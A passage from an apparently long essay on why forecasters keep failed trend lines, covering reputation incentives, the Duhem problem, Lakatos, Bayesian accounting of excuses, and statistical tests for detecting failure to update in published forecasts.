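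Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to the wish to look consistent. But writing down a number may also make people believe in it more, as writing an explanation did in the firefighter experiments. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no third group that wrote down a guess in private.

Forecasters benefit from looking consistent only if somebody remembers their earlier forecasts. Few students own two editions of a textbook, so Samuelson could have lowered his Soviet growth rate without most readers noticing. He also moved his dates for the Soviet economy overtaking the American one both earlier and later, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look consistent. The motive is more plausible for a public body whose critics keep its old forecasts, or for forecasters whom the press follows closely. In 2025, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later,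 newspapers reported a retreat.

Falk and Zimmermann add that sticking to a first choice is no sign of strength once circumstances have clearly changed. They think this is why politicians work hard to explain their changes of mind. This also gives an official forecaster a reason to wait for a visible event to blame, such as a war or a pandemic, rather than revise a little after each ordinary miss.

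### What professional forecasters do

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased*, tested the strategic explanation on interest-rate forecasts. Much like Prendergast and Stole, they start from the idea that clients see several forecasts of the same outcome before the outcome itself, so a forecaster will compromise between accuracy and imitating the pattern of able forecasters. If this explanation is right, forecasts should lean towards that pattern.

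Ehrbeck and Waldmann provide the most direct test of whether interest-rate forecasters hold back revisions to appear able. Forecasters who made larger changes had larger errors, so imitating the able ones would have meant revising too little. Instead, forecasters tended to revise too much. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their own strategic models and judged the result consistent with psychological explanations. The incentive to hold back revisions might still affect long-range forecasts, since their errors take much longer to come to light than those in interest-rate forecasts.

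Lamont (2002) found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters become more radical and less accurate as they grow older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), he used the year-end forecasts of 118 economists and 15 economic models in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992. For every ten more years of experience, forecasts of output growth were another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus.

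Lamont measured how far forecasters were from their colleagues, not from their own earlier forecasts. An economist who still predicts 3 per cent growth after everyone else has come down to 2 therefore also counts as radical. So the finding could still be consistent with the idea that older forecasters won't change their minds.

Economists who stayed with one employer moved little further from the consensus over their careers. The shift was much larger among 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names. Lamont's explanation is that owners want publicity more. This is fairly good evidence that incentives matter, because these economists' incentives changed during the period. But some may have founded firms because they had come to disagree with the consensus.

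Marinovic and colleagues estimated that forecasters in the same magazine gave their private information a weight of 0.27 from 1972 to 2004, about twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate. Competition for attention could explain the extra weight, but the researchers acknowledge that overconfidence could explain it just as well.

### Forecasts without a name attached

Forecasters who can't be identified have no reputation to protect, so their forecasts should reflect their beliefs rather than their incentives. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia does not publish who made which forecast in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) looked for Lamont's result in that survey and found the opposite. It attributes the conflict to a difference in method between that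 survey and the one Lamont used.

Forecasters seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers that they publish under their own names, because preparing a second set is inconvenient. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) presents direct evidence of this. The survey therefore may not show whether forecasters become bolder with age only when clients are watching. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous survey than in *Business Week*, although anonymity should have reduced any exaggeration.

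Gemmi and Valchev made a better comparison, between the survey's forecasters and the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The staff forecast the same variables to help set interest rates, and the Federal Reserve releases their forecasts to the public only five years later. The survey's forecasters reacted too much to their own information and too little to public information, such as the latest official figures or the average forecast from the previous round. The Federal Reserve's forecasts showed neither error. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that professional forecasters give public information too little weight in order to stand out.

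When a trend line fails, the results that contradict it are public, so a consultant who sells an unusual view gains little by conceding what clients have already read in the newspaper.

However, the Federal Reserve's staff may simply be better forecasters. Gemmi and Valchev partly answer this objection. Forecasters trying to stand out would underreact most to their colleagues' average forecast, and those in the survey did underreact to it more than to official figures. But forecasters who sincerely thought little of their colleagues' judgement would do the same. The survey also covers only the current quarter and the next four, so its results can't establish whether the same motive keeps a twenty-year growth assumption in place.

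### When the forecast brings in money

Some forecasters have reasons to prefer a high or low forecast, apart from its effect on their reputation. Stock analysts are the best-studied example, because their employers may want business from the companies they assess. In research that Marinovic and colleagues review, analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. Other researchers used mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment and found that analysts were more biased when they had less competition. These mergers change the competition without changing the prospects of the companies that analysts cover, so sincere optimism doesn't easily explain the result.

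Official forecasts often have no competitor, but one can still compare them with forecasts from people who have less at stake. American states kept their traffic forecasts high after the federal government had lowered its own. A funding motive would explain this, but not why the states' forecasts were too low during booms. In Britain, a lower productivity forecast leaves the Chancellor with less to spend, but most forecasters outside the government were also too optimistic about productivity, which suggests a shared, sincere error.

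Public works can go over budget even when the cost estimates are honest, so the overruns on nine transport projects in ten are weaker evidence of deception than they look. Suppose five towns each propose a railway that would really cost $100 million. Their honest estimates are right on average but typically off by 20 per cent, and the government funds the railway with the lowest estimate. The lowest of five such estimates will average about $77 million, so that railway will typically cost about 30 per cent more than planned.

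Selection of this kind could also explain why estimates did not improve over 70 years, because planners whose estimates are right on average have nothing to correct. The government should instead learn from the overruns by adding an allowance to whichever estimate it accepts.

But selection can explain low estimates only while someone is still choosing between projects. In the Rand study of chemical plants, managers kept underestimating the remaining cost at every later stage. That needs another explanation, unless high estimates were still getting plants cancelled.

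The rejected proposals would help to settle the question. Their estimates should be slightly too high on average if selection is the cause, and too low if planners deliberately underestimate everything. Nobody finds out what an unbuilt railway would have cost, but independent engineers could estimate the cost of every proposal before the government chooses. Anonymous bets would be another test, because planners who knew that their published figure was too low would bet on a higher one, while sincere optimists would bet on the published one. The study of transport projects compared published estimates with final costs, so it cannot show what the planners privately believed.

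## When is it reasonable to blame something other than the model?

A forecaster who wants to protect a model may still have a good excuse for a failed forecast, so we have to judge the excuse separately from the motive. This is hard because the failure alone doesn't show whether the model or one of its auxiliary assumptions was false.

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in the early 1900s. Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* illustrates it with the theory that light consists of tiny particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found the opposite. Arago, who had suggested the comparison, thought such a result would refute the theory. But the prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that water and air exert on the particles. Duhem thought physicists could have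 changed those assumptions and kept the theory if they had cared enough to try. He wrote that a physicist is less like a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect every wheel, than like a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole patient.

Forecasters have the same problem as the doctor, because nobody can observe an economy's long-run growth rate separately from its harvests, its recessions and the surveys that measure it.

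A forecaster can't count on saving a model by blaming something else. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that commentators have misread Duhem as saying that any hypothesis can be saved this way. A failed experiment doesn't show which assumption is false, but changing a particular one may not work. Duhem left the choice of what to change to good sense. The physicist Biot defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that continuing to defend it would have been logically possible, but that it would have gone against good sense. He admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a long quarrel claim to have it.

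### Neptune and Vulcan

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes two cases in which the astronomer Le Verrier defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an unseen planet. Uranus did not follow the orbit that the theory predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would account for the difference, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit precisely, without an extra planet.

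Karl Popper's rule was to accept a new auxiliary assumption to rescue a theory only if it made the whole theory more testable. He rejected one defense of the theory of the ether, a substance through which physicists once believed light travels. When an experiment by Michelson and Morley contradicted the theory, FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed an electrical effect of exactly the size needed to explain the result. Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". He later accepted that the proposal had testable consequences, though fewer than Einstein's theory had, so even Popper found the rule hard to apply.

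Both of Le Verrier's planets, Neptune and Vulcan, passed Popper's test because each gave astronomers something new to look for. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable, but continuing to believe in it was a mistake, and Popper's rule is less helpful for avoiding that mistake.

Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined how long a physicist could defend Newton's theory by blaming something else. A small planet strays from its predicted path, and the physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. Next, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. The physicist then either thinks of another explanation or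 lets everyone forget the matter. Each suggestion could be tested, but the physicist never treated a failed test as evidence against Newton's theory.

Lakatos therefore judged the whole series of excuses. He used "research programme" to mean a theory's central claims together with the changeable assumptions that protect them. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) calls a programme progressive if it leads to the discovery of unexpected facts, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. In a degenerating programme, people only devise explanations for facts they already know. His example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. They explained both failures only afterwards. The equivalent question for a repeated forecast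 is whether the excuses ever made a later version more accurate.

### What one excuse costs

Lakatos didn't say how many failures should lead people to abandon a research programme. Probability theory doesn't give a number either, but it does show how much each excuse should reduce confidence in the model.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a growth model is right and, independently, a 70 per cent chance that the weather will be normal. If both hold, growth cannot be as low as 2 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent is equally likely in each of the other three cases. Growth then turns out to be 2 per cent.

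| Combination | Probability before the miss | Probability after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, weather normal | 63% | 0% |
| Model right, weather bad | 27% | 73% |
| Model wrong, weather normal | 7% | 19% |
| Model wrong, weather bad | 3% | 8% |

The miss rules out the top row. The other rows had a combined probability of 37 per cent, so dividing each by 0.37 makes them add up to 100 per cent. The probability that the model is right falls from 90 to 73 per cent, while the probability that the weather was normal falls from 70 to 19 per cent. The forecaster should mostly blame the weather, simply because they were less sure to begin with that it would be normal. Gershman stresses that this kind of resistance to bad news requires no wishful thinking.

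Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, worked out the general formula, which Gershman uses. If h is the probability of the model before the miss, and a is the probability of the auxiliary assumption if the model is right, then

probability of the model after the miss = h × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − h × a)

The same result is simpler in odds:

new odds on the model = old odds × (1 − a)

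Here 1 − a is the probability, before the event, that the excuse would be true. Bad weather had a probability of 30 per cent, so using it as an excuse multiplies the odds in favour of the model by 0.3, from 9 to 2.7. The less likely the excuse was beforehand, the more it lowers these odds.

Suppose somebody then checks the rainfall records. If the weather was bad, only the two bad-weather rows remain, and the model's probability is 27 ÷ 30, or 90 per cent, the same as at the start. If the weather was normal, the model cannot be right. The 73 per cent for an unchecked excuse is the average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is.

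An excuse can make a theory more credible than it was before the failure if it predicts something new and the prediction comes true. Suppose we give Newton's theory the same starting numbers, with an unseen planet in place of bad weather. If the theory were wrong, astronomers might have had a 1 in 100 chance of finding a new planet in the part of the sky where Le Verrier placed it. Finding one there leaves 27 per cent for the theory and 0.1 per cent for its rivals, which raises the theory's probability to 99.6 per cent, well above its starting value. Confirming a drought doesn't have this effect, because droughts are just as common when the growth model is wrong.

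These figures hold only if the excuse, when true, explains the miss as well as a wrong model would, and often it doesn't. If half of all abnormal weather is unusually good, "the weather wasn't normal" accounts for low growth only half the time. The odds on the model are then multiplied by 0.15 instead of 0.3, and its probability falls to 57 per cent.

Gershman argues that people tend to expect a few causes with strong, reliable effects. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A forecaster with the same habit would look for a specific cause behind every miss, including those due to ordinary noise.

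### What a series of excuses costs

Suppose the forecast fails again, and the forecaster blames something new that also had a 30 per cent probability, such as a long strike. After a third miss, the forecaster makes another excuse with the same probability, and nobody checks any of the excuses. The probability that the model is right falls from 73 per cent to 45 after the second miss and to 20 after the third. The table shows how this depends on the probability of each excuse, for a model that starts at 90 per cent.

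| Probability of each excuse beforehand | After one miss | After two misses | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 69% | 53% |
| 30% | 73% | 45% | 20% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 1% |

The model can be right only if all three excuses are true. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 2.7 per cent. A forecaster who defends them one at a time can still sound reasonable every time, because the third may be just as plausible as the first.

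Lakatos's physicist can keep Newton's theory only if three excuses are all true: there is an unseen planet, a dust cloud hides it, and a magnetic field disturbed the satellite sent to find the cloud. But a physicist who started out 99.99 per cent sure of the theory would still be 99.6 per cent sure after making all three. Newton's theory had a long record of precise predictions to justify that confidence. No forecast of economic growth has a comparable record, so there is less reason to excuse a growth model's failures.

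Confirmed excuses don't count against the model in this way. Three droughts that appear in the rainfall records leave confidence in the model at 90 per cent. But they suggest droughts are more common than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should keep the model and lower the forecast.

Repeated misses also count less against a model if one lasting fault could explain them all than if each requires a separate accident. If one biased survey could have caused all three misses, the model's probability of being right stays at 73 per cent after the second and third, because only one improbable thing has to be true. But a forecaster who believes this must allow for the bias in the next forecast.

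### Conditions for a good excuse

We can reasonably ask four things of an excuse for a missed forecast. Somebody should be able to check it without relying on the miss itself. It should predict something the forecaster doesn't already know. The forecaster should be willing to apply it to successes as well. And the forecaster should state how probable the excuse was before the miss, since that determines how much the miss should lower our confidence in the model.

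In his account of the physiologist Claude Bernard's methods, Duhem says that an experimenter may not attribute a surprising result to a secondary cause "unless some special experiment has given evidence of this cause". A forecaster who blames low growth on bad weather does not meet this standard if the low growth figure is the only evidence of bad weather.

Bernard also wanted scientists to gather facts with the same impartiality whether they support a theory or contradict it. If bad weather can push growth 2 points below its trend, good weather can push it above, so a forecast that comes true in a year of excellent harvests may have overestimated the trend.

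Excusing only the misses can make a forecaster far too confident in the old trend. In the earlier example of six misses and four successes, applying Bayes' rule cut the forecaster's confidence in that trend from 80 to 8 per cent. A forecaster who excused all six misses but counted all four successes would end up 98 per cent sure of it.

### Bad weather and faulty data

The weather excuse is easy to check, because a drought should show up in rainfall and harvests as well as in the growth figures. It also implies a specific growth rate for the following year, depending on the harvest. Suppose farming accounts for a fifth of an economy that normally grows by 5 per cent a year, and a drought cuts the harvest by a tenth. Total output will be 2 per cent lower than it would have been, so growth that year falls to about 2.9 per cent. If the next harvest is normal, output returns to its old path and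 growth jumps to about 7.1 per cent. If the next harvest is just as bad, growth returns to 5 per cent, but output stays below its old path.

Bad weather can therefore explain a bad year, but it would have to keep getting worse to explain a decade of slow growth. The CIA's analysts stopped treating weather as a full explanation of the Soviet slowdown when better harvests brought only a partial recovery. A forecaster who blames the weather also shouldn't credit the model with the 7.1 per cent, since the drought made that figure possible.

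Faulty data are harder to confirm, because the forecaster needs a second set of records, preferably from people with no stake in the forecast. Employers' records provided that check for the British figures on hours worked. A confirmed fault excuses only the part of the miss it can explain, and the British revision removed at most 40 per cent of the miss. The forecaster must also distrust the same data in years when they made the forecast look good.

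A forecaster who blames the data for a miss can use past revisions to judge how much less to trust the model. If statisticians revise one growth figure in twenty by a percentage point or more, then blaming the data for a one-point miss multiplies the odds that the model is right by at most 0.05. A forecaster who was 90 per cent confident in the model should drop to 31 per cent or lower, until a revision confirms that the data were wrong.

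### Can forecasters choose convenient probabilities?

These calculations all need starting probabilities, which Bayes' rule doesn't supply. A forecaster who starts 99 per cent sure of a model will still be 73 per cent sure after three unchecked excuses, each 30 per cent likely. A less scrupulous forecaster could wait for the miss and then claim that bad weather had been 90 per cent likely all along, which would barely reduce confidence in the model. Strevens argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem problem has no solution, and offered his own. Gershman uses the method only to explain how people think, and avoids the dispute over whether it is sound.

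The more likely an excuse was to apply, the less confident the forecast could have been. Suppose a forecast would come true only if the model and three separate assumptions all held. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of holding and each assumption had a 70 per cent chance, the forecast had a 31 per cent chance of coming true. A forecaster who published it as 80 per cent likely cannot claim afterwards that each of the three excuses had been 30 per cent likely. This argument works only if the forecaster published a probability, and it does little to settle how confident anyone should have been in the model itself. The best guide to that is how well similar models have done before.

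### Do young theories need protection?

Lakatos thought that new research programmes deserve lenient treatment because they may take decades to become productive. By his account, the physicist Kaufmann refuted Einstein's theory of relativity in the same year that Einstein published it. When Newton published his theory of gravity, people already knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Anyone who rejected theories after their first failures would have rejected both.

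This is a good reason to keep working on a young theory. The work may be worthwhile even if the theory is probably false, because the reward for being right is so large. But it doesn't give a forecaster a reason to publish the theory's predictions as the most likely outcome. Lakatos thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its record stays public.

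He also held that nobody refutes a theory without a better one to replace it. Until Einstein, astronomers had no better account of Mercury's orbit than Newton's, so they had some reason to keep it. Forecasters seldom have this reason to keep a failed trend line, because they can always use the average of recent years, which needs no theory.

Few of the failed trend lines were new. Samuelson had been teaching with the production possibilities frontier since 1948, and some of the growth rates American states applied to traffic were decades old. The AI Futures Project deserves more leniency because it had published its model less than a year before METR's estimate contradicted it.

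## How can failure to update be detected in published forecasts?

Judging a forecaster's excuse also requires the original forecast, the later editions and the actual figures. These are usually scattered across years of reports, but once somebody has collected them, a few statistical tests can show whether the errors or the revisions follow a pattern. Economists designed several of these tests for forecasters who revise often, so those tests work badly on a forecaster who never changes the trend line.

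### Assembling the record

Checking published forecasts for failure to update starts with a table that has one row for each prediction, so a report with forecasts for five future years gets five rows. Each row records the publication date, the year predicted, the horizon (the time between the two), the predicted figure, any range or probability, and the conditions the forecaster stated. It also records the latest data available at the time, because a forecaster can start from a wrong figure and still have the right slope. Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, noted that most economic statistics contain measurement errors, but few people had tried to estimate how much these contribute to forecast errors.

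The OBR's 2026 evaluation report is a good model. It compares predictions for the financial year 2024-25 made in July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024, and gives the release dates of the statistics it uses as outturns. The July 2020 figures come from a scenario, which the OBR used instead of its official March 2020 forecast, made before the scale of the pandemic was clear. This choice is sensible for learning about forecasting methods, but it leaves out an official forecast. An outside evaluator should include both the scenario and the official forecast, and label each.

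A chart can show every edition of the forecast as a thin line and the actual figures as a thick line. If the thin lines keep leaving the thick one at the same angle, the forecaster has been updating the level but not the slope. A second chart of yearly changes is also useful, because a forecast of constant annual solar additions is a rising line on a chart of total capacity but a flat line on a chart of yearly additions.

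### Counting misses on each side

Define the error as the outturn minus the forecast, so that a forecast that was too high has a negative error. Then calculate

share on one side = number of errors with the commoner sign ÷ number of errors

If forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low and their errors are independent, at least eight errors out of ten will fall on the same side 11 per cent of the time, and at least nine will do so 2 per cent of the time. Eight out of ten is therefore weak evidence of bias, and nine out of ten is fairly strong.

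This count ignores the size of the errors, so it should appear alongside the average error. It can also make a good forecaster look biased. Suppose 80 per cent of railways of a certain kind cost $100 million and the rest cost $200 million, so the average is $120 million. A planner who always forecasts $120 million will be too high for 80 per cent of railways, yet will predict the total cost of a large programme correctly.

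### Comparing forecasts with outturns

A forecaster can be right on average and still be wrong in a predictable way, for example by exaggerating every boom and slump. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, looked for such patterns by fitting a straight line to the outturns and forecasts:

outturn = a + b × forecast + residual

For good forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1. The test checks both at once, because a forecaster can fail on either.

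Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent in four successive years, and growth turns out to be 1.1, 1.3, 2.2 and 2.4 per cent. The best-fitting line, outcome = a + b × forecast, has a = 0.55 and b = 0.48. When this forecaster predicts 4 per cent, we should therefore expect about 2.5 per cent.

Mincer and Zarnowitz also divided the average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + variance of residuals

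In the example, the average error accounts for 61 per cent of the total and the wrong slope for 37 per cent. The remaining error, less than 3 per cent, is scatter that no simple adjustment could remove. Four years of data are far too few for a real test.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the method to American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. Most of the forecasts failed the joint test, mainly because forecasters had underestimated total output and consumption. One group's consumption forecasts averaged $287.6 billion, while the first official estimates averaged $296.4 billion. That bias made up 76 per cent of the group's average squared error. The slopes for output were close to 1, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because output grows in most years and even a poor forecast of its level rises with it. Testing growth rates instead of levels avoids this problem.

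The regression cannot estimate a slope for a forecaster who predicts 2.2 per cent growth every year. The forecasts never vary, so only the average error can reveal the problem.

Forecasts that influence policy are also hard to judge this way. If a central bank raises interest rates because a forecast shows high inflation, the forecast may help bring inflation down. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that when a forecaster is unsure how strongly policymakers will react, even the best possible forecast can have a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 1. This is a better defence for the OBR, whose forecasts affect the budget, than for a textbook author.

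### Do revisions predict later revisions?

A forecaster who already expects to lower a forecast next year should lower it now. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable, and Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether they are. In its simplest form, the test takes successive forecasts of the same outcome and estimates

this revision = c + b × previous revision + residual

For an efficient forecaster, b is 0. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3 per cent in a future year, and news arrives that points clearly to 2 per cent. If the forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each quarter, the published forecasts will be 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 per cent. The revisions are −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 points, each half the size of the one before, so b is 0.5.

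Nordhaus found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests of forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The same unexpected events probably affected some of these forecasts, so the tests are not all independent, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result.

This test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so one can apply it today to forecasts for 2050. It needs more care with predicted dates, because a forecaster may be right to move the median date for an unpredictable event a little later every year that the event doesn't happen (as explained in the section on date drift). The revisions will then all go in the same direction even though the forecaster hasn't failed to learn.

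This test also misses forecasters who never revise. If the analyst compares forecasts for different years, it misses those who restart the same slope from a new starting point too, so the forecasts must be for the same target year, such as successive predictions of traffic in 2012.

### Do revisions predict errors?

When forecasters revise too little, the outcome usually lies further in the direction of the revision. For example, if forecasts that have just been lowered usually turn out too high, forecasters should have lowered them further. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) uses this pattern to estimate how much weight forecasters give to new information.

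Let F be the new forecast, F₀ the previous forecast of the same outcome, and E the best forecast that anyone could make with all the information now available. If the forecaster gives new information a weight of G, then

F = G × E + (1 − G) × F₀

The revision, F − F₀, is therefore G × (E − F₀), and the distance still to go, E − F, is (1 − G) × (E − F₀). Dividing the second by the first gives (1 − G) ÷ G. The outturn differs from E only because of surprises that nobody could have foreseen, so the regression is

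outturn − forecast = c + ((1 − G) ÷ G) × revision + residual

G is the same learning rate as K in the section on British productivity. In the growth example, the first revision is −0.5 points and the forecast is still 0.5 points too high, so the slope is 1 and G is one half. The OBR's long-run productivity assumption in early 2025 implied a G of 0.05, which would give a slope of 19.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23 for average forecasts of American inflation from 1969 to 2010, which implies that forecasters gave new information a weight of about 0.45. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.50, and slopes within two standard errors of it correspond to weights from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

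The weight also changed with events. Forecasters became more responsive after a few quarters of recession, and in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they showed little sign of underreaction. A sudden, visible shock seems to get forecasters' attention more than a gradual slowdown does.

The slope doesn't show why a forecaster revises too little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who knows the best forecast, but dislikes changing a published one, produces the same slope. It then measures reluctance to change what clients have been told. They doubt that reputation explains their result, because they found similar patterns among consumers and in expectations inferred from financial markets, where there is no reputation with clients to protect.

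*Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that forecasters underreacted to moderate news and overreacted to extreme news. An analyst who fits one straight line to forecast errors against revisions may get a slope near 0, because the two patterns can offset each other, and conclude that nothing is wrong. Plotting the data first can reveal the problem.

### Averages that underreact and individuals who overreact

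A slope for the average of many forecasters doesn't describe any one of them. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on 22 series of American forecasts, first for the average forecast and then for individual forecasters. A positive slope means that forecasts reacted too little, and a negative slope means that they reacted too much. The slope for the average was positive in 17 series, and statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in nine of them. The slope for individuals was negative in 14 series, and significant in eight of them.

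Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because each has different information. Suppose growth will turn out either 2 points above or 2 points below what everyone expects, with equal probability. Each forecaster gets a private hint that is 2 points too high or too low. The best response is to move halfway towards the hint. If everyone moves 60 per cent of the way, regressing each forecaster's errors (outcome minus forecast) on their revisions gives a slope of −0.17, a sign of overreaction. Averaging many forecasts cancels out the errors in the hints and leaves a very reliable signal, but the average still moves only 60 per cent of the way towards it. Its slope is therefore +0.67, a sign of underreaction.

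The table gives some of Bordalo and colleagues' results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| Forecast | Average amount too high | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 0.06 points | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.00 points | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Growth of output in current prices | 0.30 points | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.49 points | −0.02 | −0.19 |

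The last row matters most for failed trend lines. Bond yields fell over most of the period from 1992 to 2016, and forecasters kept predicting yields about half a point too high. Yet the slope for the average forecast is practically 0, which would normally mean that forecasters were responding correctly to news. A constant bias appears in the intercept, c, so anyone who reports only the slope will miss it. Bordalo and colleagues attribute the bias to forecasters adjusting only partially to the falling trend.

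Data-entry errors can make forecasters appear to overreact. If a typing error makes a forecast too high, the revision looks larger and the actual value falls further below the forecast, which pushes the slope below 0. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and still found overreaction.

### Testing a series of probabilities

Some forecasters publish the probability of an event and change it as news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for such records that requires no view about what the news should have meant. It is based on the principle that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain. For a probability p,

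movement = the sum of all the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule from sound starting beliefs, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose you toss two fair coins in turn and want to know whether both will land heads. The probability starts at 25 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 100 or 0, and movement is 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

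Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices in a large sports betting market showed almost no excess movement.

The test is better at catching forecasters who update too much than those who update too little. If a forecast starts at 50 per cent, total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject rational updating at the 5 per cent level. But a single series of tiny movements is never enough to reject it, because little news may have arrived. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the version for large collections of forecasts only when total movement is at least 3.

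Overconfidence can also look like excess movement. In Tetlock's study of political experts, forecasts made with at least 80 per cent confidence came true at most 40 per cent of the time. An expert might say 80 per cent, never change it, and be right in 40 per cent of cases. The final jump to 100 or 0 per cent then produces an average movement of 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.40. This is two and a half times what it should be, because the initial uncertainty was only 0.16. Analysts should therefore also calculate movement and uncertainty up to the last forecast before the outcome.

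The method does not work for forecasts of growth or solar capacity without probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person, because nobody can tell whether a change is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The method could be useful for the AI forecasters, who publish probabilities, but not for Samuelson's graphs.

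### Coding the explanations

These tests don't cover what forecasters say about their errors. Researchers can study that by collecting every passage in which a forecaster explains a result, including results that matched the forecast. For each passage, they can record whether the result was above, below or close to the forecast, and whether the forecaster attributes it to their own method or to an outside cause. They can also record whether the explanation cites any evidence besides the miss itself, and whether the next forecast changed to match the explanation. Tetlock's four defences can serve as finer categories. Two people should code the passages separately and then compare their answers.

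A simple measure of double standards is

asymmetry = share of misses blamed on outside causes − share of successes credited to outside causes

A forecaster who attributes 80% of misses but only 10% of successes to outside causes has an asymmetry of 70 percentage points.

Management researchers have long coded companies' annual reports in a similar way. In 1983 Bettman and Weitz found that managers tended to take credit for good results and blame outside causes for bad ones. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found the same pattern in 208 reports from Singapore, and *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) found it among public utilities.

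These researchers disagree about why managers explain success and failure differently. Managers may be trying to impress shareholders, or they may sincerely believe their explanations, since they planned for success and were surprised by failure. Tsang concluded that Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either account, while the data from Singapore better fitted sincere belief. Coding the text can reveal a double standard, but not whether the writer is aware of it.

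Accepting blame doesn't prove that a forecaster is honest. Salancik and Meindl (1984) studied 18 years of letters to shareholders and found that managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more than managers of stable companies did. They argue that these managers lacked control and wanted to look as if they had it. A forecaster might similarly admit to a mistake because a mistake sounds easier to fix than an unpredictable world. The best check is whether the forecaster's method changed afterwards.

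Some asymmetry is also justified, because bad outcomes sometimes have outside causes. Gong and colleagues (2024) therefore separate companies' outside explanations into a credible part and a strategic part. A reader of forecasts can compare the years in which the forecaster mentions droughts or high oil prices with the years in which they occurred. If droughts were just as common in years when the forecast was accurate, but the forecaster mentions them only when explaining misses, the forecaster is being selective.

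The OBR's 2026 report does well on these measures. It attributes much of the OBR's error to the 2022 energy shock, but also acknowledges that the OBR underestimated the effect of higher energy prices on wages and other prices, and says that the OBR has changed that assumption. The report also acknowledges a lucky success. The July 2020 scenarios were far too low for both government spending and tax revenue, but the two errors roughly cancelled out in the figure for borrowing, so someone who checked only borrowing would have missed them.

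### Finding silent changes

Forecasters sometimes change a figure without explaining why, or leave it alone when it should have changed. Readers can find such cases by comparing the same passage in successive editions, either side by side or with software that marks the differences. They can also compare the figures each edition gives for the same past year, checking whether the definition or unit has changed. They can then calculate the growth rate implied by the forecast, which the text may not state, as with the growth gaps behind Samuelson's crossing dates.

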